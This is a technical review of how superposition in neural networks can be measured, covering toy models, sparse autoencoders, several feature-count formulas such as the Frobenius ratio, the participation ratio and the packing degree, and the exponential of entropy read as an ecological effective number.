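# Measuring Superposition by the Effective Number of Features: Entropy Estimates from Sparse Autoencoders and Their Validation

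## Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, one per neuron, called its activations. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what trained networks compute, treat activations as carrying information about properties of the input, for example that a text is in French or that it mentions a dog. They call these properties features. For almost every trained network, nobody has a list of a layer's features to count. The number of neurons does not give the total either, because a layer can represent more features than it has neurons if the features share neurons, an arrangement researchers call superposition.

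*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to estimate superposition from activations alone. The method trains a second model, a sparse autoencoder, to break the activations into a large set of rarely active components, then uses Shannon entropy to measure how evenly the total activity spreads over them. The exponential of that entropy is an effective number of features, and dividing it by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition.

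Such a number is of interest partly because of "enumerative safety". The conclusion of *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes this as the hope of explaining a model's computations through a complete list of its features, and so guaranteeing that the model will not do something dangerous, such as deceive people. It is hard to judge whether a list is complete without some idea of how long it should be.

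### Features as directions

"Feature" is hard to define. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but this makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second limits features to properties that humans understand, but a network that predicts protein folding may well rely on a chemical structure that no human has noticed yet. They preferred the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they acknowledged that it is slightly circular. Most of this literature uses the term more loosely, to mean a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, which has one axis for each neuron.

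Suppose a layer has N neurons and represents M features. Write fᵢ for the value of feature i on some input (zero if the feature is absent) and wᵢ for its direction. The assumption is that the activation vector x is a weighted sum of the directions:

x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_M w_M

The values fᵢ may depend on the input in a complicated, nonlinear way. Only the step from feature values to activations is linear. To read feature i back out, the obvious method is to take the dot product of x with wᵢ:

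wᵢ · x = ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ, summing over all j ≠ i

The term with fᵢ is the signal. The sum is interference, the error that other active features cause when their directions overlap with wᵢ. If all the directions are at right angles to each other, the sum is zero and every reading is exact. But an N-dimensional space has room for only N such directions, so when M exceeds N, some must overlap.

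The overlap between directions is less of a problem than one might think, for two reasons that Elhage and colleagues took from mathematics. First, the number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with N, so the individual overlaps can be small. Second, a vector that is mostly zeros can often be recovered from fewer measurements than it has entries, which is the subject of compressed sensing.

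### Why sparse features can share neurons

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works out in full the smallest possible case of the trade-off, with one neuron and two features. Each feature independently has the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The neuron stores x = f₁ − f₂, so the two features point in opposite directions. A decoder reads f₁ as the positive part of x and f₂ as the positive part of −x. It is right unless both features are active, in which case they cancel and x is zero. This happens with probability p² and makes both readings wrong, so the expected squared error is 2p². Storing f₁ perfectly and always reporting f₂ as absent gives an expected squared error of p. Sharing the neuron therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half, and its relative advantage grows as the features become rarer.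 At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without.

The decoder's nonlinearity (taking the positive part) is essential, because the best linear estimate of either feature from this neuron explains only half of that feature's variance, however small p gets.

Sparsity therefore reduces the errors that arise when features share dimensions, but does not eliminate them. Shi and colleagues also placed three features in two dimensions at 120 degrees to each other. If one is active, the other two get negative readings, which the decoder sets to zero, so recovery is exact. If all three are equally active, their directions sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this case from one in which no feature is active.

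Interference only does harm in these examples because their features occur independently of one another. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders to compress lists of the words that occur in chunks of text, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Some words, such as "December" and "Christmas", tend to appear together. In the trained models, the directions of such words overlapped so that an active "December" added to the correct reading of "Christmas". This was more common when the compression was tight or when training penalised large weights. Since real text is full of correlated features, the amount of overlap in a layer is not necessarily a measure of how much information it garbles.

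Prieto and colleagues also formally defined superposition. A set of features is in superposition if each feature overlaps with at least one other in the set, and if some decoder can recover the value of every feature to within a chosen tolerance. The recovery condition excludes sets of overlapping directions that nobody could use. When a layer has more features than neurons, some directions must overlap, so a ratio of features to neurons above one is evidence of superposition if the count is right. Directions may also overlap in a layer with fewer features than neurons, so a ratio below one does not rule out overlap.

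### Polysemantic neurons

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. Polysemantic neurons are easy to find. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) mentions one in an image classifier that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. People often confuse polysemanticity with superposition, but superposition would explain it, because if a model represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons have to respond to several features.

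Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two neurons represent two features, with each feature on its own neuron. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees changes the first neuron's activation to (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and the second's to (f₁ + f₂)/√2. Each neuron now responds to both features, which makes it polysemantic, but the feature directions are still at right angles. Adding the activations and dividing by √2 therefore recovers f₁ exactly, with no interference from f₂. In their survey, Shi and colleagues use this case to argue that polysemanticity depends on the choice of axes, whereas superposition depends on the angles between feature directions, which rotation does not change.

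Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition or rotation. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network predicts that word perfectly and has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two features, the network always has to guess between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, although in their view the network has no superposition. Counting polysemantic neurons would be much simpler than computing an entropy over autoencoder components, but the count would not measure superposition.

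### The toy model

To study superposition where they could see it, Elhage and colleagues built a toy model, a small network trained to squeeze known synthetic features through a few neurons and rebuild them on the other side. Its input is a list f of M feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The network has N neurons, fewer than M, and two steps:

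x = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

W is a matrix with N rows and M columns, and its i-th column is the direction wᵢ. The same matrix, transposed, does the reading, so the network takes exactly the dot products described above. The vector b holds one adjustable offset per feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error averaged over inputs, where an importance weight ωᵢ sets how much each feature matters:

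loss = Σ ωᵢ (fᵢ − f′ᵢ)²

Depending on a feature's sparsity and importance, the network can drop it, give it a dimension of its own, or make it share dimensions with other features. One experiment used five features of decreasing importance and two neurons. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest, much as principal component analysis, a standard statistical compression method, would. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network does not represent more features than it has neurons, because doing so never improves the performance of a purely linear network.

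As the sparsity S approaches 1, inputs with exactly one active feature dominate the loss, because nearly every input that is not blank has only one. When only feature j is active, the output for an inactive feature i is ReLU((wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ), which should be zero. If the two directions overlap negatively, the output is already zero and the overlap adds nothing to the loss, which is why opposite pairs are so common. A slightly negative bᵢ can cancel small positive overlaps, like those between neighbours in the pentagon, but it also lowers the output when feature i is active.

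The experimenter generates a toy model's features, so their values on every input are known, and after training the columns of W show which direction, if any, each feature received. A trained language model has no such record of feature values and no matrix W to inspect. Toy models are therefore the obvious place to check an estimate of superposition, but they are an easy test, because features in the basic toy model are sparse, independent and linear by construction. Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

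### The sparse autoencoder

For real networks, researchers try to run the toy model in reverse: they start from the activations x and look for sparse values and directions that could have produced them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model trained for this. In the form that Bereska and colleagues use, its encoder and decoder are

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x′ = W_dec z = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_D d_D

Each entry of z is a latent, and the column dᵢ of W_dec is that latent's direction in activation space. The number of latents, D, is the dictionary size, and it is larger than N. Training minimises

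‖x − x′‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents' absolute values, called the L1 penalty, and λ sets its strength.

Without the penalty, the problem would have no useful answer, because with more directions than dimensions, infinitely many combinations generally rebuild x perfectly. The penalty favours combinations with little total activation, which in practice tend to have few active latents. The encoder thus estimates a sparse list of features like the one that the toy model compressed into a narrow layer.

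The details of SAEs differ between research groups. Bricken and colleagues subtract a learned offset from x before encoding and add it back afterwards. Bereska and colleagues omit the offset and tie the two matrices together (W_dec is the transpose of W_enc), so the same direction detects a latent and writes it back. An SAE does roughly what one layer of the network could do. More powerful methods of finding sparse combinations exist, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might recover features that the network itself cannot access.

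The L1 penalty is known to shrink latent activations. Suppose a latent has a direction of length 1 and would reconstruct the input exactly with an activation of a. Minimising (a − z)² + λz over its activation z gives z = a − λ/2, which is too small by a fixed λ/2. With λ = 0.1, an activation that should be 1 becomes 0.95, and one that should be 0.2 becomes 0.15. Weak latents lose proportionally more, which matters when a measure adds up activation magnitudes.

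Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues avoided this shrinkage in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) by using a design from Makhzani and Frey's *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013). Their TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest latents on each input and sets the others to zero. The training loss is then the reconstruction error with no L1 penalty, and the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly instead of tuning λ to reach it. The drawback is that a simple input gets the same number of latents as a complicated one. Later variants relax this constraint, for instance by fixing only the average number over a batch of inputs. Bereska and colleagues kept the L1 version for their measure but think TopK could work too.

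Latents are best treated as estimates of the network's features, and a given latent may not match any feature. The number of latents is not a count of features, because researchers choose the dictionary size. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents on the same layer of 512 neurons. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4, of which 7% were dead (they had stopped activating). Without countermeasures, the dead share in their experiments reached 90%. Excluding dead latents helps only a little, since the live ones can still overlap in meaning, split one feature among several latents, or take over part of another latent's function.

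Good reconstruction does not show that the latents match the network's true features either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with only one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible activation vector, and it would reveal no structure. There is also some doubt about whether a true list of features exists. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description after the fact, though they took the appearance of similar features in different models as a hint that features are more than a convenient description.

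## Counting features when the feature directions are known

Training a toy model rarely makes a column of W exactly zero, and the columns differ in length and overlap to different degrees, so counting the nonzero columns is not a good way to count features. Researchers have used several formulas to turn W into a number, and the results can differ widely for the same weights. Testing an estimate made from activations requires a reference value, meaning a measure of superposition computed from the toy model's known weights, and the estimate may agree with one reference value and disagree with another.

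The pentagon from the previous section is a convenient test case. It has N = 2 neurons and M = 5 features, whose directions are unit vectors spaced 72 degrees apart. The dot product of two neighbours is cos 72° ≈ 0.309, and that of two non-neighbours is cos 144° ≈ −0.809.

### Adding up squared lengths

The quickest count that Elhage and colleagues used is the squared Frobenius norm of W, which is the sum of the squared lengths of its columns:

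‖W‖²_F = ‖w₁‖² + ‖w₂‖² + … + ‖w_M‖²

In the toy models, a feature's column has a length near 1 if the network represents the feature and near 0 if it does not. The squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squared column lengths, is therefore roughly the number of represented features. Dividing it by the number of neurons, N, gives the number of features per neuron, called the Frobenius ratio here. The pentagon, with five features in two neurons, has a squared norm of 5 and a Frobenius ratio of 2.5.

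The sum is still usable when features are always active. Training then does not favor representing features separately, so the network may store N arbitrary mixtures of them. Many columns have intermediate lengths, but the squared lengths still add up to about N.

Elhage and colleagues plotted the inverse of the ratio, the number of dimensions per feature, at different levels of sparsity for a model with 400 equally important features and 30 neurons. They expected a smooth curve but found plateaus at 1 and ½. At the second plateau, the features were in opposite pairs, with each pair sharing one dimension.

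The Frobenius ratio depends on the scale of W, which is a weakness in a feature count. Doubling every entry of W quadruples the squared lengths, so the pentagon's ratio rises from 2.5 to 10 even though it has the same five features in the same directions. Training prevents this rescaling in the toy model because the same matrix writes and reads the features, so doubling it would make every reading four times too large. Most networks lack this constraint. In a ReLU network, doubling a layer's weights and offsets while halving the weights that read from it leaves the output unchanged. The ratio also fails on the weights of sparse autoencoders, as a later section explains.

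Even in the toy model, lengths are only roughly 1. The columns of a trained pentagon lie slightly off the unit circle because training adjusts them to compensate for the network's negative offsets. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) reports a larger deviation in models with 20 neurons trained on 160 equally important features, each absent 99% of the time. The squared lengths averaged about 1.40, so the Frobenius ratio is 160 × 1.40 / 20 = 11.2, although the data contain only 8 features per neuron.

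### Fractions of a dimension

To find out how much room each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues defined the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)², summing over all j, including j = i

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature. The denominator projects every column onto the feature's direction and adds up the squares, which gives a rough number of features sharing that direction. For the pentagon, the denominator is 1 + 2(0.309)² + 2(0.809)² = 2.5, so each feature has a dimensionality of 1/2.5 = 0.4. If W doubles, the numerator becomes 4 and the denominator 10, and the result is still 0.4.

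Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, use a measure that they call capacity:

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

Shi and colleagues point out that the two formulas give the same quantity, since multiplying the numerator and denominator of Dᵢ by ‖wᵢ‖² turns one into the other. Both are undefined for a column of zeros, to which Scherlis and colleagues assign a capacity of 0.

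Averaging Dᵢ over features can hide differences between them. For example, five features in three dimensions can form a triangular bipyramid, with three in a plane and the other two pointing in opposite directions along the perpendicular axis. The average is ⅗ of a dimension per feature, but the three in the plane have ⅔ each and the other two have ½. Elhage and colleagues found clusters of features at both of these values in trained models, as well as clusters corresponding to tetrahedra (¾), pentagons (⅖) and square antiprisms (⅜).

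If the features are independent and have equal variance, the capacity Cᵢ is also the squared correlation between feature i's value and its dot-product reading wᵢ · x. Reading a pentagon feature this way therefore accounts for 40% of its variance. The best linear decoder may explain more, and the share it explains is called the leverage score. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives this score as an upper limit on Dᵢ. The leverage scores sum to the rank of W, which is at most N, so the dimensionalities also sum to at most N.

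The sum of the dimensionalities therefore does not give the number of features. The pentagon's five dimensionalities add up to 2, the number of neurons, and those of five hundred features in the same two neurons could not add up to more. The measure is better suited to studying how a network divides a fixed number of dimensions among its features. Scherlis and colleagues worked this out for a toy model that squares its activations. At the optimum, each feature receives capacity until a little more would reduce the loss by no more than it would if given to another feature. The most important features can receive a full dimension, the least important can receive nothing, and those in between share dimensions.

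In that model, sharing dimensions helps only if the features have a kurtosis above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis is high when a variable's variance comes mostly from rare, large values, as it does for sparse features. If six equally important features of this kind share three neurons, each would get half a dimension. With a kurtosis of 3 or less, the network should represent three of the six and drop the others, which gives the same total capacity of 3.

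### Can dimensionality detect a dropped feature?

Bal argues that Dᵢ can be the same for a feature that the network has dropped as for one that it represents. In his example, two neurons hold three features with the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁶). The third feature is practically absent, yet he calculates a dimensionality of 1 for it.

The blind spot in this example comes from an error in Bal's formula. He cites Elhage and colleagues for the measure but writes its denominator as Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)², without rescaling wᵢ to length 1. For the third feature, the numerator and denominator are then both about 2 × 10⁻¹², and their ratio is 1. In the original formula, the rescaled direction is (0.707, 0.707), and its squared dot products with the first two columns are ½ each. The denominator is therefore about 1 and the dimensionality about 2 × 10⁻¹², which identifies the feature as dropped.

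The two formulas agree only for columns of length 1. With Bal's version, doubling W would change the pentagon's values from 0.4 to 0.1. Bal's version can also exceed 1, which makes no sense for a fraction of a dimension. For example, a feature with a squared length of 0.5 that is perpendicular to all others would get 0.5/0.25 = 2.

The error also affects how Bal describes his models with 160 features. He reports a dimensionality of about 0.08 for every feature, below the 0.1 that he uses to flag features as possibly unrepresented. He needed their squared lengths of 1.40 to see that the network did represent them, and he calls the arrangement "diffuse sharing". The original formula would give about 0.08 × 1.40 ≈ 0.11, just above his threshold. A fixed threshold is still a poor guide here, because with 160 features in 20 neurons the average dimensionality cannot exceed 20/160 = 0.125. A value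 of 0.11 therefore means that the features use nearly all the available room.

The original measure misses a dropped feature in one case. A tiny column perpendicular to all the others gets a dimensionality of 1, however short it is, because no other column overlaps with its direction. This is the exception to what Scherlis and colleagues note, that capacity approaches 0 as a column shrinks towards zero from almost any direction. This case cannot occur once the represented features span all N dimensions, which they normally do in a layer with more features than neurons. In a layer with spare dimensions, the column lengths are worth checking as well.

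### Counting columns by their relative lengths

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, count represented features with a participation ratio:

r = (Σ ‖wᵢ‖²)² / Σ ‖wᵢ‖⁴

If k columns have the same length and the rest are zero, the participation ratio r is exactly k. If the nonzero columns have unequal lengths, r falls between 1 and the number of nonzero columns. For example, four columns with a squared length of 1 and one with 0.25 give r = 4.25²/4.0625 ≈ 4.4. The participation ratio and the exponential of entropy are both Hill numbers, a family of effective numbers.

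For the pentagon, r = 5²/5 = 5, or 2.5 per neuron, which matches the Frobenius ratio. Doubling W leaves r unchanged, at 20²/80 = 5. If the squared lengths of Bal's 160 features are all close to their average of 1.40, r is close to 160, and dividing by 20 neurons gives about 8, the correct value.

Because r ignores scale, it cannot distinguish columns that are all long from columns that are all short. Suppose the features are always active and a network with 30 neurons stores 30 mixtures of 400 features, with every feature contributing equally. Each column has a squared length of 30/400 = 0.075, and the Frobenius norm correctly gives 30, but r is 400 because the columns are equally long.

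Neither count depends on the directions of the columns. If the five features of the pentagon all pointed the same way, the Frobenius ratio would still be 2.5 and r still 5, even though x would contain only the sum of the five values. Each feature's dimensionality, however, would fall from 0.4 to 0.2.

### Counting the features that a decoder can recover

Another approach is to count only features whose values a decoder can recover from the activations. Shi and colleagues define the packing degree as the size of the largest set of features in superposition, divided by N. They use Prieto and colleagues' definition of superposition, which requires features to overlap and to be recoverable to within a tolerance ε. A feature is recoverable to within ε if the decoder's mean squared error on it is at most ε times the feature's variance.

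The earlier example of two opposite features in one neuron, each active with probability p, shows how much the decoder matters. The Frobenius ratio is 2, the participation ratio is 2, and each feature has a dimensionality of ½. The decoder that takes the positive parts of x and −x errs on each feature with probability p². Since a feature's variance is p(1 − p), the decoder explains this share of it:

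R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

Both features count if p is at most ε/(1 + ε), which makes the packing degree 2. But linear decoders explain at most half the variance, so if the decoder must be linear, the packing degree is 0 at any tolerance below ½, even though the weights are the same.

The choice of tolerance can matter just as much. At p = 0.05, the positive-part decoder explains 94.7% of each feature's variance, so both features count at a tolerance of 0.1 and neither counts at 0.05. The packing degree also changes with p, which is a property of the data and does not appear in W.

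The gap between decoders persists in larger layers. Shi and colleagues review results on how wide a layer must be for a decoder to recover any k active features out of a much larger set. A single fixed linear map needs a width that grows almost as fast as k². Decoders that solve an optimisation problem for each input can succeed with a width proportional to k, up to a logarithmic factor. It is unclear which kind of decoder is the right standard for a trained network, because the next layer usually applies a linear map and a simple nonlinearity, and it may use a feature without recovering its value accurately.

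For the pentagon, suppose that the features are rare and any decoder is allowed. When one feature is active, x lies on one of five rays from the origin, which identifies both the feature and its value. Errors occur only when two or more features are active together, and these errors become negligible relative to each feature's variance as the features become rarer. All five features therefore count, and the packing degree is 2.5. If only linear decoders are allowed, they explain 40% of each feature's variance, so the packing degree is 0 at any tolerance below 0.6.

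The table gives all four measures for some small arrangements of features in two neurons. The packing degrees assume that the features are rare and independent, that any decoder is allowed, and that the tolerance is small.

| Columns of W | Frobenius ratio | Dimensionality of each feature | Participation ratio | Packing degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 2.5 | 0.4 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Pentagon, W doubled | 10 | 0.4 | 5 | 2.5 |
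| Five copies of one unit vector | 2.5 | 0.2 | 5 | 0 |
| Two perpendicular unit vectors | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The packing degree in the last row is zero because the two features do not overlap and so are not in superposition, even though a decoder can recover both perfectly. Leaving out such features can also hide that there are more features than neurons. For example, if one neuron holds a single feature and another holds an opposite pair, a decoder can recover three rare features from two neurons, but the packing degree is 1 because only the pair counts.

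### When every feature gets a direction

Guo and colleagues used the participation ratio to study how width affects a toy model. They generated 10,000 equally important features, each active with probability 0.005, giving an average of 50 active features per input. In narrow models, the features fell into two groups, one with columns of length around 1 and one with columns of almost no length. The features were statistically identical, so the data did not determine which ones the network kept. As the width increased, more features joined the first group. The researchers report that models with 350 or more neurons represented every feature, with columns of nearly equal length.

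All the models were in superposition, because r exceeded N at every width. The transition is between representing some of the features and representing all of them. Guo and colleagues explain it by comparing the error from dropping a feature with the interference from representing it. The error equals the feature's variance at any width, while the interference increases with the number of active features and decreases with width. For large models, they estimate that full representation begins at a width of the order of E ln(M/E), where E is the average number of active features. Here that is 50 × ln 200 ≈ 265 neurons, which is the right order of magnitude.

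Below the transition, "the number of features" could mean the 10,000 in the data or the smaller number that have a direction in the layer. An estimate from activations can at best find the smaller number, because a dropped feature does not affect x. Above the transition, the two numbers are equal, and r stays at 10,000 however wide the layer becomes. The number of features per neuron then falls only because there are more neurons, from 10 at a width of 1,000 to 2 at a width of 5,000.

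The agreement is weaker when some features are more common than others. Guo and colleagues also trained models in which the probability of a feature being active followed a power law. Narrow models were more likely to represent the common features, and a model had to be wider than before to represent every feature. The columns for represented features no longer had equal lengths, and those for more common features were somewhat shorter. Any inequality in length lowers r, so r is less than the number of represented features even when the network represents every feature.

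A feature that has a direction may still not have a readable value. In the large-model approximation with equal feature frequencies, full representation starts at twice the width where representing a feature and dropping it produce the same error. The error from representing a feature is inversely proportional to width, so at that point it is still about half of the feature's variance. Reducing it to a tenth would take about five times as many neurons. By this estimate, a model at the transition has a participation ratio of 10,000, but its own decoder recovers no feature to within a tolerance of 0.1.

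## The exponential of entropy as an effective number

Ecologists use both the participation ratio and the exponential of Shannon entropy to count species. Bereska and colleagues apply the exponential to the latents' shares of total activation. The formula works for any list of shares that add up to 1, so small examples without a neural network can show how it behaves.

### From entropy to a number of types

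Suppose a collection contains several types, and type i makes up a share pᵢ of it. The Shannon entropy of the collection is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where types with a share of zero contribute nothing. Entropy measures how uncertain one is about the type of a randomly drawn member. If there are n equally common types, each share is 1/n, the entropy is ln n, and its exponential is n. For unequal shares, F = exp(H) is therefore the number of equally common types that would have the same entropy. Ecologists call this an effective number of types.

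Four types with shares 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125 have entropy 0.5 ln 2 + 0.25 ln 4 + 0.25 ln 8 = 1.75 ln 2 ≈ 1.213, so F = 2^1.75 ≈ 3.36. The exponent 1.75 is the average number of yes/no questions needed to identify the type of a random member. The best strategy is to ask about the types in order, starting with the most common. This takes one question half the time, two a quarter of the time and three otherwise.

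F is between 1 and the number of types present. It approaches 1 when one type makes up almost the whole collection, and equals the number of types when all are equally common.

Entropy itself is a poor count. Jost points out in *Entropy and diversity* (2006) that eight equally common species have an entropy of 3 bits and sixteen have 4 bits, although most people would call the second community twice as diverse. He compares using entropy as a diversity to using a sphere's radius as its volume. A seemingly small fall in entropy, from 4.5 to 4.1 (in natural logarithms), reduces the effective number of species from 90 to 60.

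### The Hill numbers

Hill's *Diversity and Evenness* (1973) describes a continuum of effective numbers, which differ in how much they count rare species. The formula is

D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

where q is the order. At order 0, every type present adds 1 to the sum, so D₀ is the plain number of types. At order 1, the exponent is undefined, but the formula approaches exp(H) as q approaches 1. At order 2, it gives 1/Σ pᵢ², which is the participation ratio. For the four shares above, Σ pᵢ² = 0.34375, so the Hill numbers of order 0, 1 and 2 are 4, about 3.36 and about 2.91.

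Tuomisto's *Defining, measuring, and partitioning species diversity* (2017) defines diversity as the number of equally abundant types that would give the observed mean share, which makes the effect of the order easier to see. At every order, diversity is the reciprocal of a mean of the shares, with each share weighted by itself. The order determines the kind of mean. Order 2 uses the arithmetic mean (0.344 in the example), order 1 the geometric mean (0.297), and order 0 the harmonic mean (0.25). Small shares lower the harmonic mean the most, so rare types raise the count most at order 0.

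| Collection | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125 | 4 | 3.36 | 2.91 |
| Ten types at 9.9% each and 100 at 0.01% each | 110 | 10.8 | 10.2 |
| One type at 55% and nine at 5% each | 10 | 5.35 | 3.08 |
| Five types at 20% each | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the second row, the hundred rare types together make up 1% of the collection. They add 100 to the count at order 0, less than 1 at order 1 and about 0.2 at order 2.

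The last two rows show that the ranking of two collections by effective number of types can depend on the order. The uneven collection has the larger number at orders 0 and 1, and the even one does at order 2. Newman and Peres-Neto discuss a conservation biologist who can protect only one of two such communities, and connect the choice to value judgements. If two layers of a network had activation shares like these, their ranking by effective number of features would also depend on the order.

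### Why equal groups should add up

If every species is split into equal numbers of males and females and each sex is counted as its own type, every Hill number doubles. Jost calls this the doubling property. In the entropy, the split replaces each term −p ln p with two terms that add up to −p ln p + p ln 2. Since the shares p sum to 1, the entropy rises by ln 2 and its exponential doubles, however uneven the original shares were.

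More generally, pooling m equally large groups that have the same effective number and no types in common should multiply that number by m. This is the replication principle. Jost illustrates it with two bird communities, one in Costa Rica and one in Indonesia, each with 50 equally common species and none shared. Each community has half of the 100 pooled species, but comparing raw entropies suggests that it has 85% of the total diversity, since ln 50 / ln 100 ≈ 0.85.

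The replication principle is a reasonable requirement for a count of features. If a layer used one set of features for text and a separate set for images, and the two sets were equally large, active and uneven, the total should be twice the number in each. But the principle does not determine which order to use. According to *The Hill numbers synthesize and generalize measures of trait polygenicity* (2026), which applies these numbers to the genetic variants behind a trait, the principle and five further conditions narrow the choice to the family of Hill numbers, but not to a single order.

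### Is entropy the only right choice?

In their appendix, Bereska and colleagues make the stronger claim that only Shannon entropy, up to a constant factor, has all the properties they list for a feature count, which makes its exponential the principled choice. These properties are optimal coding, additivity for independent sets, continuity, a maximum at equal shares, and an increase whenever a feature with positive probability is added.

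Additivity, continuity and a maximum at equal shares do not distinguish order 1 from order 2. The logarithm of a Hill number of any order is additive over independent attributes, so the Hill numbers themselves multiply. If the members of a collection vary independently in colour and size, with effective numbers of 3 and 2, the combinations of colour and size have an effective number of 6. Hill numbers of every positive order are also continuous and largest when all shares are equal.

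Coding does single out entropy, since the average length of an optimal code depends on H, as in the example with yes/no questions. But that code identifies one randomly drawn member of the collection. A count of types does not obviously need to be tied to code length, and whether code length is related to the number of neurons a layer needs is a separate question.

The usual mathematical reason for preferring order 1 is a rule about groups. Suppose the collection consists of groups with no types in common, where group k has a share w_k of the total and an internal entropy H_k. The total entropy is then

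H = H_w + Σ w_k H_k

where H_w is the entropy of the group shares. Taking exponentials, the effective number of types is the effective number of groups times an average of the effective numbers within them. Leinster's *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) gives a decomposition of this kind for other orders too, but the weights in the average change. With two groups that have shares of 0.8 and 0.2, order 1 gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Order 2 squares the shares and rescales them, which gives the larger group a weight of 0.94, and order 0 gives both a weight of 0.5. This is one precise sense in which order 1 favours neither common nor rare types, as Jost puts it. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) cites a proof that only order 1 meets all the usual requirements and also splits into independent within-group and between-group parts.

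This split is useful to an ecologist comparing diversity within and between forests, but a single count for a layer does not need it, because nobody divides the features into groups. The exponential of entropy (order 1) and the effective number of order 2 are both sensible conventions for such a count. If the two orders give different results when comparing two layers, the axioms do not determine which is right.

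All these Hill numbers also depend on the assumption that types are completely different from one another, so two nearly identical types count as two. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) gives this limitation as a reason to look for other measures outside ecology.

### Adding a type can lower the count

Adding a feature does not always raise the exponential of entropy, contrary to the last property on Bereska and colleagues' list. Two types with a weight of 1 each have shares of ½, so F = 2. Adding a third type with a weight of 18 changes the shares to 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. The entropy then falls from 0.693 to 0.394, and F falls to about 1.48.

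The rule about groups shows when this happens. If a new type takes a share t of the enlarged collection, the old types form a group with share 1 − t, and the new entropy is

H′ = −t ln t − (1 − t) ln(1 − t) + (1 − t)H

The first two terms come from the split between old and new types, and they raise the entropy. The last term is smaller than the old entropy H because the old types now make up less of the collection. F rises most, by exactly 1, when t = 1/(F + 1). In the example, this happens when the third type has a weight of 1. If its weight is above about 6.8, the third type lowers F.

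With more types, a newcomer needs much less dominance to lower the count. If 100 types each have a weight of 1, a newcomer with a weight above about 2.75 reduces F, and one with a weight of 10 reduces it from 100 to about 89. A layer could therefore have fewer effective features after gaining a feature, because the new one is more active than the rest.

Another continuous formula would not solve the problem, because two of the listed properties, continuity and the guaranteed increase when a type is added, conflict. As the new type's share approaches 1, the collection approaches one with a single type, whose effective number should be 1. A continuous measure that ignores absent types must therefore also approach 1, even if it was 2 before the new type was added. The measure of order 0 always increases, but it is not continuous, since it jumps by 1 when a type's share goes from zero to even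 one in a billion.

A weaker version of the property is true. If all types are equally common, more types always give a higher F. Adding a type can lower F only if it makes the shares less even.

### Effective rank and the limit of N

The same formula can count dimensions instead of types. *The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) divides a matrix's singular values by their sum and takes the exponential of the entropy of the resulting shares. The singular values of a covariance matrix are its eigenvalues, which are the variances along a set of perpendicular axes, so its effective rank is the number of axes with equal variance that would have the same entropy. Del Giudice (2020) similarly describes effective dimensionality as an equivalent number of perpendicular dimensions with equal variance.

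Roy and Vetterli's example can be read as four variables arranged in a ring, each with a variance of 1. Neighbours have a correlation of ρ and opposite variables a correlation of ρ². At ρ = 0, the effective rank is 4. At ρ = 0.5, the eigenvalues are 2.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25, and the effective rank is about 3.08. At ρ = 0.9, the effective rank is about 1.49, although the ordinary rank is still 4. The participation ratio of the eigenvalues, which is the order-2 version of the effective rank, is 2.56 at ρ = 0.5.

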